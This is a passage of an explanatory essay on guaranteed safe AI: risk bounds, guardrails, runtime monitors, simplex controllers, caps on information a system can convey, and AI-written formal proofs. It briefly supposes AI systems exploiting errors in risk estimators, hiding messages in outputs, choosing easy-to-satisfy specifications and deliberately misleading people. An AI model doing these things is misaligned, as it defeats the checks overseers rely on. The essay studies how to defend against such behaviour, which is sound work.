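Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features increase the payout. There are 1,024 possible lists, each with the same prior probability. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 turns, and a guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated risk is too high.

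Over 10,000 games, the results depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked few levers and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, it blocked nearly all of them, so there were few explosions but little reward. The guardrail based on the bound for independent data was similarly cautious. At intermediate values of α, the method did about as well as averaging the risk over all theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse.

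The risks in this experiment were far above one in a million. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the bound is guaranteed to hold with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is uninformative unless α is below about one in 1,000. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than guaranteed, but mostly for the safer levers. For levers with a true risk of 50%, it was usually too low. Guaranteeing that the bound has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing would require an α below one in a billion, and the guardrail would then block almost everything.

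In a blog post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that the method could become safer as computers get faster, because the estimated posteriors converge on the correct ones with more computation and no extra data. That would remove one source of error, but it would not help with the two theories of the grid, because the correct posterior of the pessimistic theory after 50 years is 14%. The post also lists excessive caution as an open problem, along with the danger that an AI agent will learn to exploit errors in a neural network's estimate of the risk.

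### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, criticised guaranteed safe AI in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that if you prove something relative to a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to work directly on what could go wrong and why.

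Andrew Dickson made a similar objection, which Nora Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that its landing software was free of certain faults, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. He argues that proofs can cover only simplified and uncertain descriptions of the world, and perhaps only for short periods.

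Ammann agrees that every model is imperfect but replies that a model can be inexact without being wrong. She calls this *sound overapproximation*. For example, a model might include only the assumption that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the assumption is true, a proof based on it holds in the real world, even though the model doesn't predict the exact temperature. Such a model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

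They also disagree about whether DNA can be proved safe. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology to prove that a DNA sequence is safe for humans. Ammann says that a much narrower check would be enough to show that a virus can't infect people. A program would compare every protein that the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. The check would err on the side of caution, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It rules out infection if there is no other way into a cell, but it doesn't test for other kinds of harm, so a virus that destroyed crops could pass.

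Overapproximation replaces many small errors with one claim that is either true or false, and for a risk limit of one in a million, that claim has to be extremely reliable. Suppose a grid model assumes only that demand will stay below the highest level of the past 50 years. If the years are alike and independent, next year has a 1-in-51 chance of breaking the record. Engineers can raise the assumed maximum by 10% or 50%, but the records can't show that the chance of exceeding it is as low as one in a million. A physical limit is better evidence. If the wires into a district can't carry more than a certain current, demand there can't exceed it, whatever people do.

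Raising the limit also requires the verifier to show that the grid can cope with higher demand. If it can't, the certified risk goes up. Ammann's argument works best where engineers understand the physics well and can use large safety margins. She recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, and says it is a poor fit for chatbots.

Her other main defence is a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares what happens with what the model predicted. If the two diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. In the example at the start of this section, possible flaws contributed one in 10,000 to the yearly risk. A monitor that caught 99.5% of the dangerous departures in time would reduce this to one in two million. To show that a monitor is this reliable, engineers would need to see it catch about 600 such departures without a miss, by the rule of three. They could simulate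 these departures, but only those caused by the kinds of flaw they had thought of.

A monitor works well for flaws that appear gradually, such as a transformer running hotter each day than the model predicts. It is much less useful for catching errors in small probabilities. If the model estimates the chance of some failure at one in a million per day and the real figure is one in 10,000, everything will look normal for about 27 years on average, and the first sign of the error may be the blackout itself.

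Ammann also suggests verifying only a few steps ahead and then repeating the check with fresh measurements. This stops errors in the predicted state from building up. But the total risk over a year still includes every step, so this approach doesn't relax the requirement on ε.

The way an AI system uses the model can make a flaw more dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Imagine 10,000 plans that all carry a real risk of one in 1,000, and a model that wrongly rates one of them at one in a billion. A random choice would almost never pick that plan, but a system searching for the lowest risk would pick it every time. An estimate of 1% for the risk if the model is flawed may therefore be too low for a controller that a powerful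 AI system has optimised against the model.

Dalrymple et al. and Ammann argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can inspect them. That is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to an informal judgement, but it is not enough to support a particular number, because a claim of one in a million needs much more reliable assumptions than a claim of 1%, the bound in one of Ammann's own examples of a useful guarantee.

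A certified bound of one in a million is still useful when the model is uncertain. If the total risk is one in 10,000 and the certified part is one in a million, engineers know that almost all the risk comes from possible errors in the model. They can stop refining the proof and look for causes the model leaves out. They can also test the model on smaller events, as Ord and colleagues recommend. A grid model that is wrong about the number of small outages is probably wrong about big ones too.

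### Codes that nobody should be able to break

Cryptographers have worked with far smaller probabilities for decades. The chance of guessing a random 128-bit key on the first attempt is one in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The calculation is exact, but it measures the risk only if attackers have no better method than guessing. Nobody has proved this for the codes in common use, and for most of them a proof would show that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers trust these codes because many capable people have tried to break them and failed.

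In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased AI models had led each company to mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that internet security depends on. These weaknesses were there from the start. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. They have not published the methods, and both plan to move their systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027.

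The arithmetic of guessing keys was correct, but it rested on an assumption that failed. Suppose that, before the discovery, a careful user had put the chance of somebody finding a practical attack at only one in a million. That would have been more than 10³² times the chance of guessing a key, so the length of the key would have had almost no effect on the user's total risk.

The newer standards depend on different mathematical assumptions, and the joint statement says that the weaknesses don't affect them. AI systems have started to test those assumptions too. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers describing a theoretical quantum attack on the foundations of two of the standards. *Anthropic's AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) identifies the two as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and *Q&A* (Sandle, 2026) reports that the attack doesn't threaten current encryption.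 In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, though no production system was affected.

The joint statement says that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". World models can earn trust this way only to a limited extent. A cryptographer can attack a code as often as they like without hurting anyone, and a successful attack is often easy to confirm. For example, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see that it recovers the keys. But nobody can create a once-in-a-million-years storm to check whether a grid model predicts its effects correctly.

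## Which systems could be given a one-in-a-million guarantee?

An engineer can make a limit of one in a million easier to prove by designing the system so that the proof is short and needs few assumptions about the world. Steve Omohundro, who has worked with Max Tegmark on provably safe systems, argued for this in a comment on Andrew Dickson's critical post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. For example, a programmer can write only loops with a fixed number of rounds, which obviously stop. This avoids the halting problem, which sceptics often bring up and which means that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. The restriction limits what the system can do, because it also rules out some programs that would have worked well.

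### Proofs that harm is impossible

If a verifier shows that harm is impossible in the model, the bound is zero for any horizon and any number of copies. The verifier also doesn't need probabilities for the inputs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a proof that two subsystems never run at the same time.

The best-known proofs of this kind are about software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from interfering with each other's memory. A grid operator could use such a kernel to separate a neural controller from the program that enforces its safety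 limits. In the proofs' formal model, the network can't overwrite those limits, whatever its size or outputs.

The kernel has few features, because each one needs its own proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out that when people do the verification by hand, they must also redo much of it whenever the requirements change. The proof also assumes that the hardware works. If a memory fault corrupts the safety limits once in 100,000 years and this causes a blackout, the real annual risk is ten times the one-in-a-million limit.

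Power lines sometimes fail, so nobody can prove that a blackout is impossible under all conditions. But the verifier can prove that a blackout is impossible as long as no more than k lines are out at once, then bound the probability that more than k are out at once. For example, if a grid has 50 lines, each fails independently on one day in 10,000, and crews repair every fault by the next day, the probability that more than two lines are out on a given day is about one in 50 million.

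| Failures the grid must survive (k) | Combinations the proof must cover | Yearly risk of more than k failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 0.45% |
| 2 | 1,276 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 20,876 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The neural controller now appears only in the yes-or-no part of the proof, and the probabilities come from a short sum. Grid operators commonly plan for the loss of any one major component. A grid that could survive any three failures would easily meet the limit in this example, but it would need a lot of expensive spare capacity. The sum assumes independent failures, so the engineers would have to calculate the risk from storms separately.

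### Fewer possible actions

A system is easier to verify if it can do less. Ammann describes an extreme case, in which an AI system proposes a solution to a problem and a verifier checks that the solution is correct and that no other exists. The AI system can only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. It therefore has almost no way to hide a message or a harmful side effect in the solution.

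Most practical problems have more than one solution, so Ammann would also accept a cap on how much information the choice of solution can convey. The cap has to cover the total over the whole period of use. A grid controller that chooses between two certified settings every four seconds can convey nearly 8 million bits a year, or about a megabyte, the length of a long novel.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies similar restrictions to the buildings where AI models run. To protect the models from the most capable states, it proposes dividing a data centre into separate parts, with formally verified protocols between them and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and software that rarely changes, which would rule out many of the jobs that people now give to AI agents.

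### Training a controller with its certificate

A developer can also train a controller and its certificate together. A checker looks for states where the certificate breaks one of its conditions, and the training program uses these counterexamples to adjust both networks. The loop ends when the checker can confirm the conditions everywhere. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* proposes infrastructure that would store certificates alongside their world models and pass failed checks back to AI agents for the next attempt.

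Because the controller can change too, making it more cautious can compensate for a loose bound. In the earlier random walk, which moves up with probability 0.3 and causes harm at +17, the Hoeffding method narrowly failed to certify the one-in-a-million limit. Suppose training can lower the probability of an upward step. The next table shows how low that probability must be for each type of certificate to prove the limit.

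| Certificate | Highest probability of an upward step | True risk at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best exponential | 0.307 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hoeffding | 0.296 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Azuma at best | 0.093 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Straight line | None | – |

Going from 0.3 to 0.296 is a small concession that lets the developer use a fast, simple method. The Azuma method would require a far more cautious controller. With a straight line, the bound stays at about 75% even if upward steps are very rare. For a power grid, fewer upward steps might mean sending less electricity than the lines can carry.

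### A simple controller in reserve

The *simplex architecture* combines a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one, called the *baseline controller*. A monitor watches the capable controller and switches to the baseline controller in time to keep the system safe. Ammann describes a version called black-box simplex, in which the verifier only has to show that the system stays *recoverable*, meaning that the baseline controller could still bring it back to safety. The verifier doesn't have to show that the capable controller is always safe. The monitor needs to look only about two steps ahead.

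For example, a neural network might trade the electricity stored in a city's 200-megawatt-hour battery, whose connection can carry at most 300 megawatts. The baseline controller can stop the trading and start gas turbines, which take ten minutes to begin supplying the whole city. The battery can lose up to 50 megawatt-hours in that time, so the situation is recoverable as long as the battery holds at least that much. The network makes a decision every four seconds, and the battery can lose at most another 0.67 megawatt-hours over two decisions. The monitor therefore hands control to the baseline controller when the charge falls to 50.67 megawatt-hours.

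The proof works by induction. The battery starts with enough charge, and the network stays in control only while the charge will still be high enough two decisions later. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over in time. The proof holds for any network, even one designed to cause a blackout. But the network has to leave a quarter of the battery unused, and it would have to leave three quarters unused if the turbines took 30 minutes to start.

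But turbines don't always start. If they fail once in 1,000 attempts, each handover carries that risk, and the network can influence how many handovers there are. A network that ran the battery down every day would cause 365 attempts a year and a 31% chance of a blackout. The engineers can prevent this by keeping the network switched off after a handover until someone has found the cause. If that limits handovers to one a year, the turbines must fail less than once in a million attempts. That is still demanding, but a few turbines and a switch are much easier to analyse than a neural network.

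The baseline controller also limits what the capable one can do. An AI system might be able to run a grid with very little reserve, in conditions that no simple controller could handle. The monitor would have to prevent this, because nothing could take over if the AI system failed.

### Do short guarantees add up to a safe year?

Dickson predicted that researchers would at best get guarantees "over short periods of time". Ammann agrees that how long a guarantee can last is an open question, but thinks even short ones are useful. An operator can approve a system for a limited period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved the next period. Shorter periods are easier to verify but leave less time for verification. She also points to the simplex architecture, which is designed so that short checks are enough.

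Her reply works for proofs that harm is impossible, as long as each period ends in a recoverable state. With 20 megawatt-hours in the battery, the city has power for at least four minutes, so a one-minute guarantee is true. But if the city keeps drawing 300 megawatts, a blackout is already unavoidable because the turbines can't start in time.

A bound of one in a million per hour allows a risk of about 0.9% per year, so keeping the yearly risk below one in a million requires an hourly bound nearly 9,000 times lower. To prove such a bound by sampling, the verifier would need 14 million years of simulated operation for every hour it certifies, as much as it would need to certify a whole year at once. By the earlier estimate for a grid controller, that would keep 30 million processor cores running continuously.

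An operator can divide the yearly risk budget unevenly by adding up the bounds as the year goes on and switching to a safe mode before the total exceeds one in a million. If the safe mode adds no risk, the risk for the year stays below one in a million without an analysis of the year as a whole. If the bound is 10⁻¹¹ for a quiet hour and 10⁻⁷ for a stormy one, the quiet hours use about 9% of the budget, which leaves room for nine stormy hours. In a tenth stormy hour, the operator has to use the safe mode's simple controller, perhaps just when the advanced one would be most useful. Dickson's objection therefore still applies to systems that always carry some risk and have no safe mode.

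### What AI provers change

Until recently, proofs were too expensive for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that proofs usually cost more than the bugs they would prevent, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code. Large projects often took experts years, so developers verified only critical components such as kernels, compilers and cryptography. Kleppmann expected AI to automate the work within a few years.

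Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many inputs to see whether it crashes. They converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a crash. The number of possible inputs has about 160 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all.

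Claude's proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

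Other groups have had similar results:

- Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.
- Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof that covers everything a complete Linux program does as it runs. Experts guided the AI models. The proof is about the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.
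- The author of *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* directed a group of AI agents that designed a chip and proved a theorem from 1990 in a proof checker. The chip design went off for manufacture within weeks, though the author is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that others could do the same.

None of these projects tried to bound the probability of a physical accident, but they show that AI has made long proofs much easier to find. This should help with probability bounds too, because an AI prover doesn't have to stick to one template. For the random walk with a rare jump, it could try adding a linear term to the exponential without a person suggesting it.

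Faster search doesn't help if every certificate is too long to write down. Even if computers could handle certificates a thousand times longer, that would only halve the width of the cells in a grid over ten variables. If complexity theorists are right, some safe systems have no short certificate. An AI system can sometimes avoid this problem by designing a different controller that does the same job and is easier to verify.

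### What people still have to check

The 6.5 million lines of proof by Chaudhuri and colleagues depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. Lean, the proof-checking program, can confirm the proof, but people have to judge whether those 26,000 lines are right. An AI system that wrote both the specifications and the proofs could choose a specification that is easy to satisfy and leaves out what matters. Proofs about an encrypted protocol also assume that nobody can break the ciphers it uses.

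Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels in *Formal Verification is Overrated*: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. AI provers have made it much easier to prove that an implementation meets its specification. The gap between implementation and reality is fairly small for software, because a processor's manual defines what each instruction does. It is larger for a power grid in a storm, whose behavior no manual defines. Even for software, the guarantees for the 123 libraries apply only within a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes.

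Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but argued that many of the hardest problems come earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann expects AI assistants to help there too, for example by finding surprising consequences of a draft model. She doesn't want to automate the modelling completely, because an AI system could make mistakes or deliberately mislead people. She also limits her proposal to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, because a more capable system might cause harm in a way that no model includes.

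Ammann thinks the best candidates are systems that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic. People can be part of such a system if their individual choices average out. Suppose a million homes each have a kettle that is on 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average 10,000 kettles are on, and the chance that more than 10,600 are on at a given moment is about one in a billion. But at half-time in a televised cup final, many thousands of people may put the kettle on at once. Engineers then have to include the television schedule in the model or rely on a physical limit such as the capacity of the wires.
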